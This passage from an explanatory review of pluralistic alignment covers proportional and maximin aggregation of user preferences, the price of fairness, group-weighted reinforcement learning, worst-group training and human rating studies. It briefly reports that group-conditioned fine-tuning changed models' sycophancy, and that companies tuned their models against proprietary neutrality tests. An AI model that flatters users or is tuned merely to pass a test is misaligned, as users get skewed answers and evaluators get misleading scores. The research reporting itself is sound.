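- **Population-proportional alignment.** Each group's favourite gets at least a certain fraction of the group's share, and 1 / Σ u_j is always a safe value for that fraction.
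- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose people always choose the response they prefer. The lowest win rates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the model gives A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each. The minority gets a utility of 0.27, much less than its 0.60 under maximin. It can't improve this by lying, because it can't push A's lowest win rate below 0.8 or raise the other two above 0.2. The majority can gain a little by pretending to rank B last, which removes B from the policy, raises the majority's utility from 0.77 to 0.80 and lowers the minority's to 0.20.

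Hidden information limits how proportional the policy can be. In the two populations with responses X, Y and Z, every win rate is one half, so the model gives each response a third of the time. If half the users like a response best, its proportional share is one half, so it gets only two thirds of that share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every population.

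A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but each gave at least one group's favourite no probability. The proportional policy won 60%, but it gave every group's favourite a probability of at least 49% of that group's share. A further parameter shifts the policy towards the responses with the highest u_i, which raises the win rate and lowers proportionality. At a moderate setting of this parameter, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.061 for RLHF and 0.012 for Nash learning.

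The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on simulated preferences about colours and on GPT-4.1's choices for readers who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. Proportionality in the table is the lowest fraction of its share that any group's favourite received:

| Data | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional | Proportionality, DPO |
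|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For colours, the model's win rate fell by 24 points, and the worst-served group's favourite colour still got only 9% of its share. The method did better on style, but the difference on expertise was negligible. Kim and colleagues suspect that these results are less clear because of errors by GPT-4.1, which also sorted the responses into groups.

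The axioms on proportionality and manipulation concern only each group's first choice. They don't limit how much a user may dislike the responses that other groups want, and they don't require giving any probability to a compromise that is everybody's second choice. They also work best with a short list of options. When a model can write millions of different answers, almost every user may have a different favourite, and a guarantee proportional to group size then gives each user very little.

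## What protecting the worst-off costs in average satisfaction

In theory, protecting the worst-off lowers average utility whenever it requires a different policy from the one that maximizes the average. In the example with responses A, B and C, moving from the highest-mean choice to the maximin choice lowers average utility from 0.80 to 0.60, a loss of 25%. Experiments often show much smaller losses. The majorities' win rates hardly changed under MaxMin-RLHF, and robust decoding sometimes raised both the average and the lowest reward.

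### The largest possible loss

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), calculate how bad the loss can get when a planner divides scarce resources, such as landing slots or network capacity, among n people. They define the price of fairness as

(highest possible total utility − total utility under the fair rule) / highest possible total utility

They study two rules. One is maximin, after dividing each person's utility by the best that person could get. The other is proportional fairness, which is Nash welfare with equal weights. Suppose everyone's best achievable utility is the same and the planner can mix options in any proportion, as a lottery over responses does. The price is then at most

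- 1 − 4n / (n + 1)² for maximin
- 1 − (2√n − 1) / n for proportional fairness

| People | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The maximin bound is exact for every n, but the proportional bound is exact only when n is a square number, such as 100. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact proportional bound for all other n, which lowers the figure for two people to 6.7%.

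Bertsimas and colleagues reach the maximin bound with an example about network traffic, and the same utilities can arise with a language model. Suppose three of five users want response A, while the other two each want a different response that nobody else wants. Each user gets a utility of 1 from the response they want and 0 from any other. Always giving A yields a total utility of 3. Maximin gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so every user averages 1/3 and the total is 5/3, which is 44.4% lower.

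If 50 of 100 users want the same response and the other 50 each want a different one, a model following maximin must divide its probability equally among 51 responses. Total satisfaction then falls from 50 to just under 2. Under Nash welfare, the model gives the shared response half the time, and the total falls by only 49%. The worst case for Nash welfare is when ten users agree and the other 90 each want something different, which reduces the total from 10 to 1.9.

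Real populations rarely look like this. Although the bound depends on the number of people, the actual loss depends on how many incompatible demands they have. If the A, B and C example describes 100 users, maximin lowers average satisfaction by 25%, far below the limit of 96.1%, because there are only two kinds of taste and B suits both fairly well. If everyone's favourite is the same correct answer, the loss is zero.

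The loss also depends on whether the developer counts users or groups. If the majority and the minority are treated as two players of equal weight, B has a higher total than A, 1.2 against 1, so maximin causes no loss. The 25% loss appears only when each user counts once. A developer whose two groups differ greatly in size therefore can't rely on the low bound of 11.1% for two players.

Some losses are larger than those in the table. Suppose one response is worth 1 to the first user and 0 to the second, while another is worth 0 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Giving each user half of their best result lowers the total from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 40% even with only two users. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the loss is greatest when one person could get a great deal and all the others very little.

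The loss can also be much larger if the model has to give one fixed response. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a choice between satisfying one of two people fully and splitting the resources in a way that is nearly worthless to both. If the split is worth 0.05 to each, maximin selects it, and the total falls from 1 to 0.1. An even lottery between their favourite responses would give each person an average of 0.5 without lowering the total, though every response would still disappoint one of them.

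### Training on the mean or the minimum

*APPA* compares three ways of combining the groups' rewards during reinforcement learning: their mean, their minimum, and a weighted combination that adapts to each group's past results. It uses two datasets. In one, the groups are countries and the 2,554 questions come from international opinion surveys. In the other, the groups are parts of the US population, defined by traits such as religion, income or region.

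Depending on the task, the model either estimates what share of people would choose each answer to a survey question or ranks the answers by popularity. The prompt refers to "a typical group" without naming one, so the model has to give a single answer that suits all the groups as well as possible.

A group's score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's answer matches the group's opinions. In both training and the final test, a separate model supplies those opinions by predicting the group's survey responses. The scores therefore measure how well one model's output matches another's prediction, not how satisfied anyone would be.

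#### How the adaptive weights work

After each round of training, the algorithm updates a running score for each group:

h_g = 0.8 · (previous h_g) + 0.2 · (the group's average score in this round)

In the next round, group g gets a weight proportional to

exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1)

and the weights α_g add up to one. If r_g is the group's score for a particular answer and N is the number of groups, the reward for that answer is

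log((1/N) · Σ exp(α_g · r_g))

Suppose two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, so their weights are 27% and 73%. If their scores for the current answer are also 0.8 and 0.7, a small gain for the second group raises the reward about 3.7 times as much as the same gain for the first. The better-served group still counts, which it would not if the reward were the minimum score. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of their mean or less, the algorithm switches to the plain mean.

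#### Results

The table shows the average score across groups, then the worst group's score. "Majority" is a model fine-tuned on the most common answer to each question. All three kinds of reinforcement learning start from this model.

| Task and model | Untrained | Majority | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares, countries** | | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.682 / 0.672 | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
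| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 / 0.659 | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.723 | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| **Shares, US groups** | | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.763 / 0.658 | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.681 / 0.561 | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
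| **Ranking, countries** | | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| **Ranking, US groups** | | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
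| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

On the first task, training on the minimum never lowered the average by more than 0.005 compared with training on the mean. The largest drop was in Llama's ranking of answers across countries, where the average fell by 0.075, or 14%, while the worst group gained only 0.014.

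Training on the minimum sometimes gave the worst group a lower score than training on the mean. On the first task, this happened in three cases: Gemma with countries, Llama with countries (by only 0.001), and Llama with US groups. When Gemma ranked answers across countries, training on the minimum left the worst group at 0.420, below the untrained model's 0.434.

The adaptive weights gave the worst group a higher score than the mean did in every row, by up to 28%. They also gave a higher average than the mean in every row except Gemma's ranking for US groups. They usually gave a higher average than the minimum too, but not in Qwen's estimates for US groups, which the table leaves out. There, the minimum averaged 0.823 and the adaptive weights averaged 0.780.

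These results provide little evidence about any unavoidable trade-off. Training on the mean is supposed to maximize the average, so if training had found the best policy for each reward, the adaptive weights could hardly have produced a higher average. Qwen's average was even lower after training on the mean (0.726) than before any training (0.730). The differences therefore seem to reflect how well each reward guided the training more than how far the groups' interests conflicted. The researchers give no error bars, so a gap of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

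### What people's ratings show

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, ran an early test with real people. Small groups of participants in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one. The researchers then chose the statement with the highest value of

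W_α = ((1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where u_i is participant i's predicted agreement. This is the mean at α = 0, approaches the geometric mean, and so Nash welfare, as α approaches 1, and approaches the minimum as α grows without limit.

Participants rated statements chosen by all three rules, and no rule did reliably better by its own standard. In the only comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance, statements chosen for the highest mean had higher minimum agreement than statements chosen for the highest minimum.

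Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules had similar effects because choosing for the mean already helped the dissenters. The statement chosen for the mean had higher average and minimum agreement than one the same model wrote without any selection. Errors in the reward model are another possible reason, since the minimum depends on a single predicted score. About half the questions also did not divide the group, so there was often little conflict to resolve.

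Leaving out participants' opinions had a clearer effect than changing the rule. When the researchers hid one or two participants' opinions from the model, those participants' agreement with the resulting statements was 0.47 points lower than the others' on a seven-point scale, although they rated the statements' quality about the same.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a much larger study of sharper disagreements, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and read one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. Some responses argued for one side, while balanced ones gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs.

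The researchers look for the response that both sides approve of equally, among those that can't be improved for one side without becoming worse for the other. If approval can vary smoothly between the sides, this is also the maximin response. The balanced response came closest to this target most often. The two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5% on average, and approval was less than 10% lower than for a response that took the participant's own side.

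That comparison is demanding, because no common policy could give both sides a response that argues for their own view. People therefore gave up less than about 10% by sharing one answer instead of each getting a partisan one. However, approval on a survey may not predict which model people would use every day. The researchers also produced the balanced responses by prompting GPT 5.4, not by training or decoding a model for the least satisfied side, so the study shows that good compromises exist but doesn't test the methods meant to find them.

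### Lessons from classification

Researchers have been testing worst-group training on classifiers for much longer than on language models. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with strong regularization can greatly raise accuracy on the worst group while average accuracy stays high. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a method is necessary and compared it with two simple ways of balancing the data. Reweighting draws examples from small groups more often, and subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest.

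The four benchmarks contain misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. It then fails on the few land birds that the makers of the dataset pasted onto a water background. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
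|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Subsampling did about as well as group DRO on three of the four, although it threw away most of the data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images. Training was also about seven times faster. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains this result theoretically for one type of linear classifier, whose decision boundary depends on the most extreme examples. If extreme values are common in the data, a larger group has more of them and pulls the boundary in its favour. Balancing the groups removes this advantage.

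Group DRO was clearly better on MultiNLI, by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues think this is because the dataset's shortcut, a negation word such as "never", appears in only a small part of the data. Balancing eliminates the shortcut but discards a lot of useful information, while group DRO can correct for the shortcut more gently.

Information about the groups mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. When the researchers chose training settings and stopping times by average accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy often peaked early and then declined. Without strong regularization or early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points and subsampling lost 1.5.

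The study reports only worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't show how much balancing lowers average accuracy. It also concerns questions with a correct answer, where a classifier can be right about every bird by ignoring the background. When two groups want different things, no response can be the favourite of both. Still, balancing is a sensible baseline for preference training. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, an ordinary reward model trained on equal amounts of data from both groups came within six points of maximin for the worse-off group.

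### Where the cost comes from

The average can fall for several reasons, and only some of them are permanent.

| Cause | Does more data remove it? | Does a group-conditioned policy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed preferences | No | Yes, if groups may get different answers |
| Limited model capacity | No | No, since the same weights serve every group |
| Little data from small groups | Yes | No |
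| Unstable optimization | Only partly | Largely, since ordinary training then suffices in theory |

#### Opposed preferences

With a common lottery, the 25% loss in the A, B and C example remains even if the developer knows everyone's utilities exactly. A group-conditioned policy can give A to the majority and C to the minority, so everyone gets a utility of 1, whereas the best common policy averages 0.80.

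The coffee ratings studied by Brodkey and colleagues show the same effect on a smaller scale. Their method, which uses group labels, gave all six groups lower distortion than Nash learning did. One of the groups was the whole population, so average satisfaction was higher too. Ratings of answers about the sky gave a similar result.

Conditioning a model on groups can have other drawbacks, though. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that fitting a model to a group's opinions also changed its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some kinds of sycophancy rose while others fell, so the change did not show in an average score, and the pattern differed from group to group. The groups also gained unequally from the same amount of data and training. The study did not control for how much a group's members disagreed among themselves, which might explain part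 of this.

#### Limited capacity

A model with too few parameters may be unable to represent a good compromise, or a separate answer for each group. In *APPA*, the adaptive weights did poorly on estimates for US groups with Qwen, the smallest of the three models. *APPA* attributes this to limited capacity but doesn't test the explanation. All three models had at most three billion parameters, and reinforcement learning adjusted only small add-on matrices, so larger models with full training may face a smaller trade-off.

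#### Scarce data

When the budget for human feedback is fixed, a comparison collected from one person is a comparison not collected from another. *Who Should We Listen to More?* studies this choice when an AI simulator labels whatever people don't. The simulator predicts some people's preferences better than others', so the method spends more human labels on those it predicts badly. It measures how well the data represent person i by U_i, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels. The priority of a new human label is then roughly

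(expected reduction in error) · w_i · (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where w_i is a fixed weight for people whom the application is particularly meant to serve. At ρ = 1, only this weight and the expected reduction in error count. At ρ = −5, a setting used in the experiments, someone with a U_i of 0.6 has 2.7 times the priority of someone with 0.8, other things being equal.

The researchers simulated the process with existing datasets, giving priority to a chosen tenth of the people and to those whom the data represented badly. Replacing 20% of the AI labels with true ones closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. The test used artificial personas, but it suggests that a developer can help poorly represented people and still achieve most of the possible gain in the average.

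A large enough budget removes this trade-off if developers collect more than one comparison from each annotator. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to determine which response is better for the worst-off, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also points out.

#### Unstable optimization

Training on the minimum uses one group's reward at a time and ignores the information in the others. This may explain why it sometimes did worse than training on the mean, for both the average and the worst group, in the *APPA* experiments. More data makes the estimates of each group's reward less noisy, but training can still switch abruptly between groups. Smoother weights, regularization, early stopping and the parameter χ in Group Robust Preference Optimization address this problem more directly.

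### What developers do now

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, developers of frontier models usually pool everyone's comparisons. Political neutrality is one area where companies do try to treat groups evenly. In July 2025 the White House required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". According to Stray and colleagues, AI companies responded by tuning their models against neutrality tests. These tests are proprietary, cover only the divide between US liberals and conservatives, and don't include ratings of the answers from people on either side.

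A test for political slant also sets no minimum level of satisfaction. A model that refuses to discuss abortion has no slant, but both sides may find the refusal useless. When Stray and colleagues measured approval directly, the default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more popular with the liberal side on average. Grok's responses were not, though their lean varied by issue. Approval was also lower for politically charged questions than for neutral ones.

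Developers could measure each group's satisfaction by asking real people to rate models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 participants in the UK and the US, from 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics, to evaluate 28 existing models. Developers could use a similar panel to report the least satisfied group's rating next to the average, and to measure how both change when they train a model to raise the lowest rating.
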